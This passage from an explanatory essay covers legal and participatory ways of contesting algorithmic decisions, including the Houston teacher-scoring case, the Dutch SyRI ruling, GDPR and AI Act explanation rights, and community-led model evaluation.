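| The use | The office allocates flats by forecasting crime | That the office uses the program, and for what | Anyone it affects, or an organisation acting for them |
| The program's existence | Nobody should rank tenants by risk | Little about how the program works | Voters, or people who can argue that it violates a right |

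An individual appeal works well for the mistaken arrest. It rarely fixes the other problems, because it covers only whether the office applied its rules correctly to one person. A Northside applicant with an accurate record has nothing to correct, even if police would probably have missed the same offence in Southside.

Applicants also can't work out an error rate from their own cases. If the program wrongly refuses 20 percent of good tenants from Northside and 5 percent from Southside, each refused applicant knows only about their own refusal, which could have happened in either district. Appeals also don't change the program. If it refuses 100 good tenants and five of them appeal and win, the other 95 are still refused, and next year's applicants face the same program.

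Some people never learn that they have anything to appeal. Patients who miss out on extra help because of a model, as in the American case that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, may not know that a model was used to assess them.

### Teachers' scores in Houston

In 2012 the school district in Houston, Texas, began rating teachers with EVAAS, a program made by SAS Institute. The program predicts pupils' scores from their earlier test results and attributes the difference between the predicted and actual scores to the teacher. In a simplified example, if a class is predicted to average 60 points and averages 55, the teacher's "value added" is −5. Courthouse News reported that the district announced a goal of firing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

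Seven teachers and their union sued, arguing that the scores were inaccurate and unfair and that the tests did not match what they had to teach, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS*. But SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and would not share them with the teachers or even the district, so no teacher could check a score.

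In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith rejected the teachers' claim that using the scores was irrational, because the law lets governments use crude tools. A Tennessee court had already called such scores blunt but permissible, according to Midpage's summary of the Houston case. But Smith let the teachers pursue a second claim, that the district had denied them due process. Under the US Constitution, a public employer must give staff like these a fair chance to dispute the reasons for a dismissal, and the teachers could not dispute a score that nobody could reproduce.

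The opinion also quotes the district's reason for not correcting individual scores. Changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score. So even an undisputed error, such as a pupil listed under the wrong teacher, might have gone uncorrected.

The two sides settled in October 2017. The district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores to dismiss teachers, according to Education Week (2017). The AFT, the national teachers' union, said the settlement ended the practice in Houston because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

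No court decided whether any teacher's score was wrong. One plaintiff, Daniel Santos, had won teaching awards but was rated "ineffective". That is some evidence against his score, although the district could have answered that awards and test results measure different things. The teachers won by showing that they lacked information, which was much easier than proving an error in a program they were not allowed to see.

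### A Dutch system for finding fraud

Dutch campaigners challenged a whole system instead of particular results. SyRI (from the Dutch for "system risk indication") linked files held by benefits agencies, the tax office, municipalities and other bodies to produce risk reports, which named people officials should investigate for possible fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes an earlier project that compared water use with the living arrangements of people on benefits in 65 municipalities. Low water use might mean that a claimant lives elsewhere, or only that the claimant is careful with water.

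Individuals could do little by appealing, because the authorities told people about a risk report only if they asked. Five organisations and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union joined them. In February 2020 the court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the system's use was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The law was no longer binding, and the government did not appeal.

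The claimants stopped the system by showing that outsiders could not check its risk reports, and they did not have to find a false one. But the court objected to the law "in its current form", so the judgment does not rule out a more open system that uses the same records and the same idea of a suspicious household.

### Explaining a refused phone contract

The most important recent European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce that decision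 asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company should tell her.

According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The company might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. In a made-up case, she might learn that two years at her current address would have been enough, and that the company's file shows only one. She could then check the file against her lease.

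If a company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exempt all trade secrets from disclosure. In Houston, by contrast, secrecy left both the teachers and their employer unable to check the scores.

An explanation like this helps people correct their own records, but it doesn't show whether the company misjudges some groups more than others, or whether time at one address is a fair sign of reliability. A forecast is also hard to refute with a single case, and only the results for many customers can test it. If the company gives a customer a 30 percent chance of missing a payment and she never misses one, the forecast may still have been sound, because 70 of every 100 such customers are expected to pay on time.

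### The law in December 2026

The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such a decision when a contract requires it or the person has agreed, but the person can then give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human review it.

Companies could once avoid these rules by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice closed this gap in 2023, as Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) describe in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that calculating the score already counts as the decision if the other firm relies heavily on that score.

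*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision that seriously affects them on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that score credit, sort job applications or assess claims for benefits. Wendehorst and Dorffner think it covers almost any use that could substantially influence the decision, even if a person makes the final choice. It could therefore help an applicant if the official who examined their case trusted the computer's advice too much. It provides only an explanation, so the applicant would have to rely on another law to get the decision changed.

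Probably no one can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. But the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which Parliament and the Council adopted in July, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that class these systems as high-risk, without changing Article 86. So the right to an explanation about high-risk systems formally applies before the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk take effect.

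A transitional rule further weakens the right. The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before its high-risk rules apply only if their designs later change significantly. Read literally, this excludes every high-risk system in use today unless its design changes in that way. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a bank could keep using an old scoring program indefinitely without complying if it doesn't significantly change the design.

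| Right | What a person can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about how an automated decision was made | In force; the Court of Justice explained it in 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 16 | Correction of inaccurate personal data | In force |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review and a chance to contest the decision | In force; since 2023 it also covers some scores that others rely on |
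| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of an AI system's part in a decision | Formally in force since August 2026, but perhaps unusable before December 2027 |

The GDPR may change too, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording its Article 22 as part of a wider package. The parts of that package outside the AI Act still seem to be under negotiation, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the consultancy usd.

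The right to correction is easier to apply to a file than to a chatbot. In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint for a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. Noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model. A corrected answer can't show whether it is, because a model can answer correctly and still contain false information. Someone would have to examine the model's internal states to find out.

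### Designing a right to contest

The GDPR gives people the right to contest a decision but barely specifies how. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, compare this right with three older ways of handling disputes. They classify each by how detailed its rules are and by whether it mainly sets a procedure or also gives people a right to a particular result.

| | Mainly a procedure | Also a right to a result |
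|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | US copyright complaints: a website removes the material, then restores it if the person who posted it objects and the complainant does not sue | US credit card disputes: a customer has 60 days to report a billing error, and the lender must correct it or explain the charge within two billing cycles |
| Broad standards | The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision | Europe's "right to be forgotten": a search engine must remove outdated or irrelevant links about a person unless the public interest in them is greater |

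Kaminski and Urban argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulating systems in advance. Audits and impact assessments can find general faults before anyone uses a system, but designers can't foresee every unusual case. The person affected can often spot an error in such a case because she knows the facts, for example that a debt listed under her name belonged to her former flatmate.

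Detailed rules suit errors like that one, which can be settled by checking a document. They are quick and leave a company little room to delay. They suit disputes about categories less well, since no document can prove that time at one address is an unfair sign of reliability. A broad standard could cover such disputes, but the company would usually be the first to judge its own system. Under either approach, the person who has been misjudged has to do the work, and may not have the time. That is a good reason to let organisations bring complaints and to make companies look for similar cases when one appeal succeeds. If the Houston district had found one pupil listed under the wrong teacher, it could have checked the other class lists.

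### Evaluations by the people described

These rights don't help much when a model misdescribes a culture or group without making a decision about anyone. Researchers have tried to find such errors by asking the people described.

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri and colleagues worked with 36 people in Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. The participants helped choose prompts about their own cultures and discussed the pictures that image models produced in group sessions. The paper reports three kinds of failure. The models did not recognise some well-known cultural subjects. They treated the dominant group as the default, for example by showing India when the prompt could have meant anywhere in South Asia. They also repeated outsiders' clichés, such as poverty and exotic scenery.

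These failures correspond to different distortions. A missing subject is an omission, and treating South Asia as India is a kind of merging. The clichés are harder to classify, because a single picture of a poor street can be accurate. The error is in the whole set of pictures, so a person who sees only one can't notice it. The researchers studied only outputs, so a model might have represented a subject internally but failed to draw it.

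For *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."* (2023), Gadiraju and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a language model about disability and marked its answers. They seldom called an answer openly offensive. More often they recognised stereotypes, such as stories in which a disabled person exists to inspire others or waits for an able-bodied person to help. A filter for insults would let nearly all of these through. Participants often blamed the training data and suggested adding texts that portray disability positively.

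That remedy could introduce its own distortion, because a model that learns mostly from positive accounts may understate how often disabled people encounter inaccessible buildings or lose benefits. Texts by many disabled people, whether positive or not, would improve accuracy more. Neither study reports that its findings led anyone to change a model.

### Labels that a community controls

Wikipedia uses programs to flag edits that may damage an article. When outsiders or developers test such programs, they often decide which answers count as correct. In *Wikibench*, Kuo and colleagues (2024) let Wikipedia's volunteer editors choose the examples and labels themselves. This gives the editors more control than participants in a focus group, who describe a problem and leave the decision to others.

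Each editor can label an edit as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith. The edit also has a shared main label, which editors can discuss and change. If three editors call an edit damaging and two disagree, the main label may be "damaging", but the record keeps all five judgements. If a program accepts this edit, its mistake is less clear than if all five editors had called the edit damaging.

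In a trial on Wikipedia, the data captured agreement, disagreement and uncertainty among the editors. The editors also refined the definitions of the labels and debated which edits to include, so they could challenge the categories as well as individual answers. The study produced a way to test models but did not retrain one. Wikipedia is an unusually easy place to try this because its editors already settle disputes in public and can read every edit, whereas tenants can't read each other's files.

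### A speech model built by Māori broadcasters

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own model instead of asking a company to correct one. It had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted a program to transcribe them. In 2018 it invited people to read phrases aloud. In ten days about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech with matching text. The first model trained on them was 86 percent accurate, and Te Hiku later reported 92 percent.

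The broadcaster also kept control of the recordings. It turned down outside companies that wanted the data, and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, that allows only uses that benefit Māori. The community decided what to record, what counted as a correct transcription and who could use the result.

This approach changed a model, but it did not give Te Hiku control of other people's models. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including more than a thousand hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's researchers objected that OpenAI had used the language without asking its speakers, who would have little power to correct the model's mistakes. Even if a community builds a more accurate model, most people may still use one like Whisper.

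### Who speaks for a community that disagrees?

Some disabled people prefer "disabled person" and others "person with a disability", so no single label satisfies everyone. Lawsuits have a similar problem, because the people who sue may not be typical of the group affected. The two individuals who challenged SyRI were both published authors, and one was also a lawyer, so they were not typical of people on benefits. The case did not require them to be, because the court had to decide whether the system violated a right, and a right does not depend on how many members of a group want to use it.

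Disagreement matters more when somebody has to choose a label, because a majority vote can discard the views of a minority within the group. For example, if 70 reviewers are Hindu and 30 are Muslim, a vote on what a typical South Asian wedding looks like could produce the same default that Qadri and colleagues' participants criticised. Wikibench avoids this by keeping every judgement, but a program that flags edits must still accept or reject each edit.

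*Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) proposes making that choice openly. Its model predicts how each of many reviewers would label a comment. The user decides who sits on a "jury", for example six women and six men, and the system gives the jury's predicted verdict. When people who work with such systems chose their own juries, 14 percent of the classifications changed.

This shows how much can depend on whose views are counted, but the jurors are only predictions. Wang and colleagues found that language models imitating survey participants make members of a group sound too alike, and predicted jurors could have the same fault. It would be safer to ask real members of the group about the cases where the predicted jurors disagree most.

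### Facts, categories and experience

A sceptic could accept that a community should choose the words and categories used to describe it, but argue that factual claims about it can be corrected only by measurement, not by its members' experience. People can be mistaken about their own group, and a teacher who feels competent may be a poor teacher.

That division is too neat, because experience is often the best evidence about a particular fact. The Austrian customer knew how long she had lived at her address, and a person with impaired vision knows that people can have views about immigration without being able to see a border. A Bangladeshi reviewer can tell that a supposed picture of Dhaka shows another city, and anyone can check the reviewer's claim against a map or photograph.

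Experience is much weaker evidence about how often something happens. A resident of Southside may know of three unreported burglaries but can't tell from them whether the two districts have the same amount of crime. A survey of victims can show this, even though it consists entirely of people's reports of their own experiences, because researchers ask a representative sample the same questions. So a focus group can reveal that a model makes a certain kind of error, but researchers need other methods to measure how common the error is.

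A group's claim to define a category is strongest when the category mainly describes how its members see themselves, and weaker when the category has to predict something that others can observe. Patients, for example, can reasonably object to a name for their illness, but their objection doesn't settle which symptoms belong to it.

### Whether participation changes anything

Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which a company consults people to make a decision look fair. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. The workers who labelled ImageNet's pictures participated through their work but had no say in the categories. Consultation lets people comment on a project that somebody else controls. Participation as justice requires lasting relationships and a real share of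 power.

By this standard, the two focus-group studies were consultation, while Te Hiku had real control. Consultation is arguably still worth having. The disabled participants identified stereotypes that an insult filter would miss, and anyone can now test for them, even if the company that owns the model does nothing. If people refused to take part, developers would have to rely on their own guesses. These benefits justify the research, but they don't justify a company citing it as proof that the community approves. A company could make its consultation more credible by stating beforehand which decisions remain open, and by publishing what it changed and what it rejected. The housing office's tenants would have good reason to refuse to take part if the office had already signed the contract for its scoring program.

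General-purpose models raise a further difficulty because nobody can list everyone they affect. In *Participation in the age of foundation models*, Suresh and colleagues (2024) argue that communities can't meaningfully shape a model meant to work for everyone and every purpose, and that discussion at that level tends to produce principles too vague to settle particular cases. They propose participation at two more local levels. People in a field such as health care, finance or journalism would develop shared data, tests and rules, and the people affected by a single application would help decide how it works.

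In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on general principles for a chatbot, then trained a version of Claude on the result. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang and colleagues report that this model showed less social bias than a comparison model on nine measures and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Public input can therefore change a general-purpose model, but the company chose the method, the country and how to turn the votes into training. A principle such as "be impartial" also wouldn't correct a false belief about Denby, because a model could follow it perfectly and still put the town in the wrong country.

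Local participation can deal with such details, but Suresh and colleagues recognise that an error in a general model can recur in every application built on it. If a model confuses two regional words for a symptom, a hospital whose patients notice can correct its own system, but a second hospital has to discover the error for itself. Shared tests for the whole field would spread the first hospital's discovery, but only the developer can correct the general model, and in most places no law requires it to act on what the patients found.
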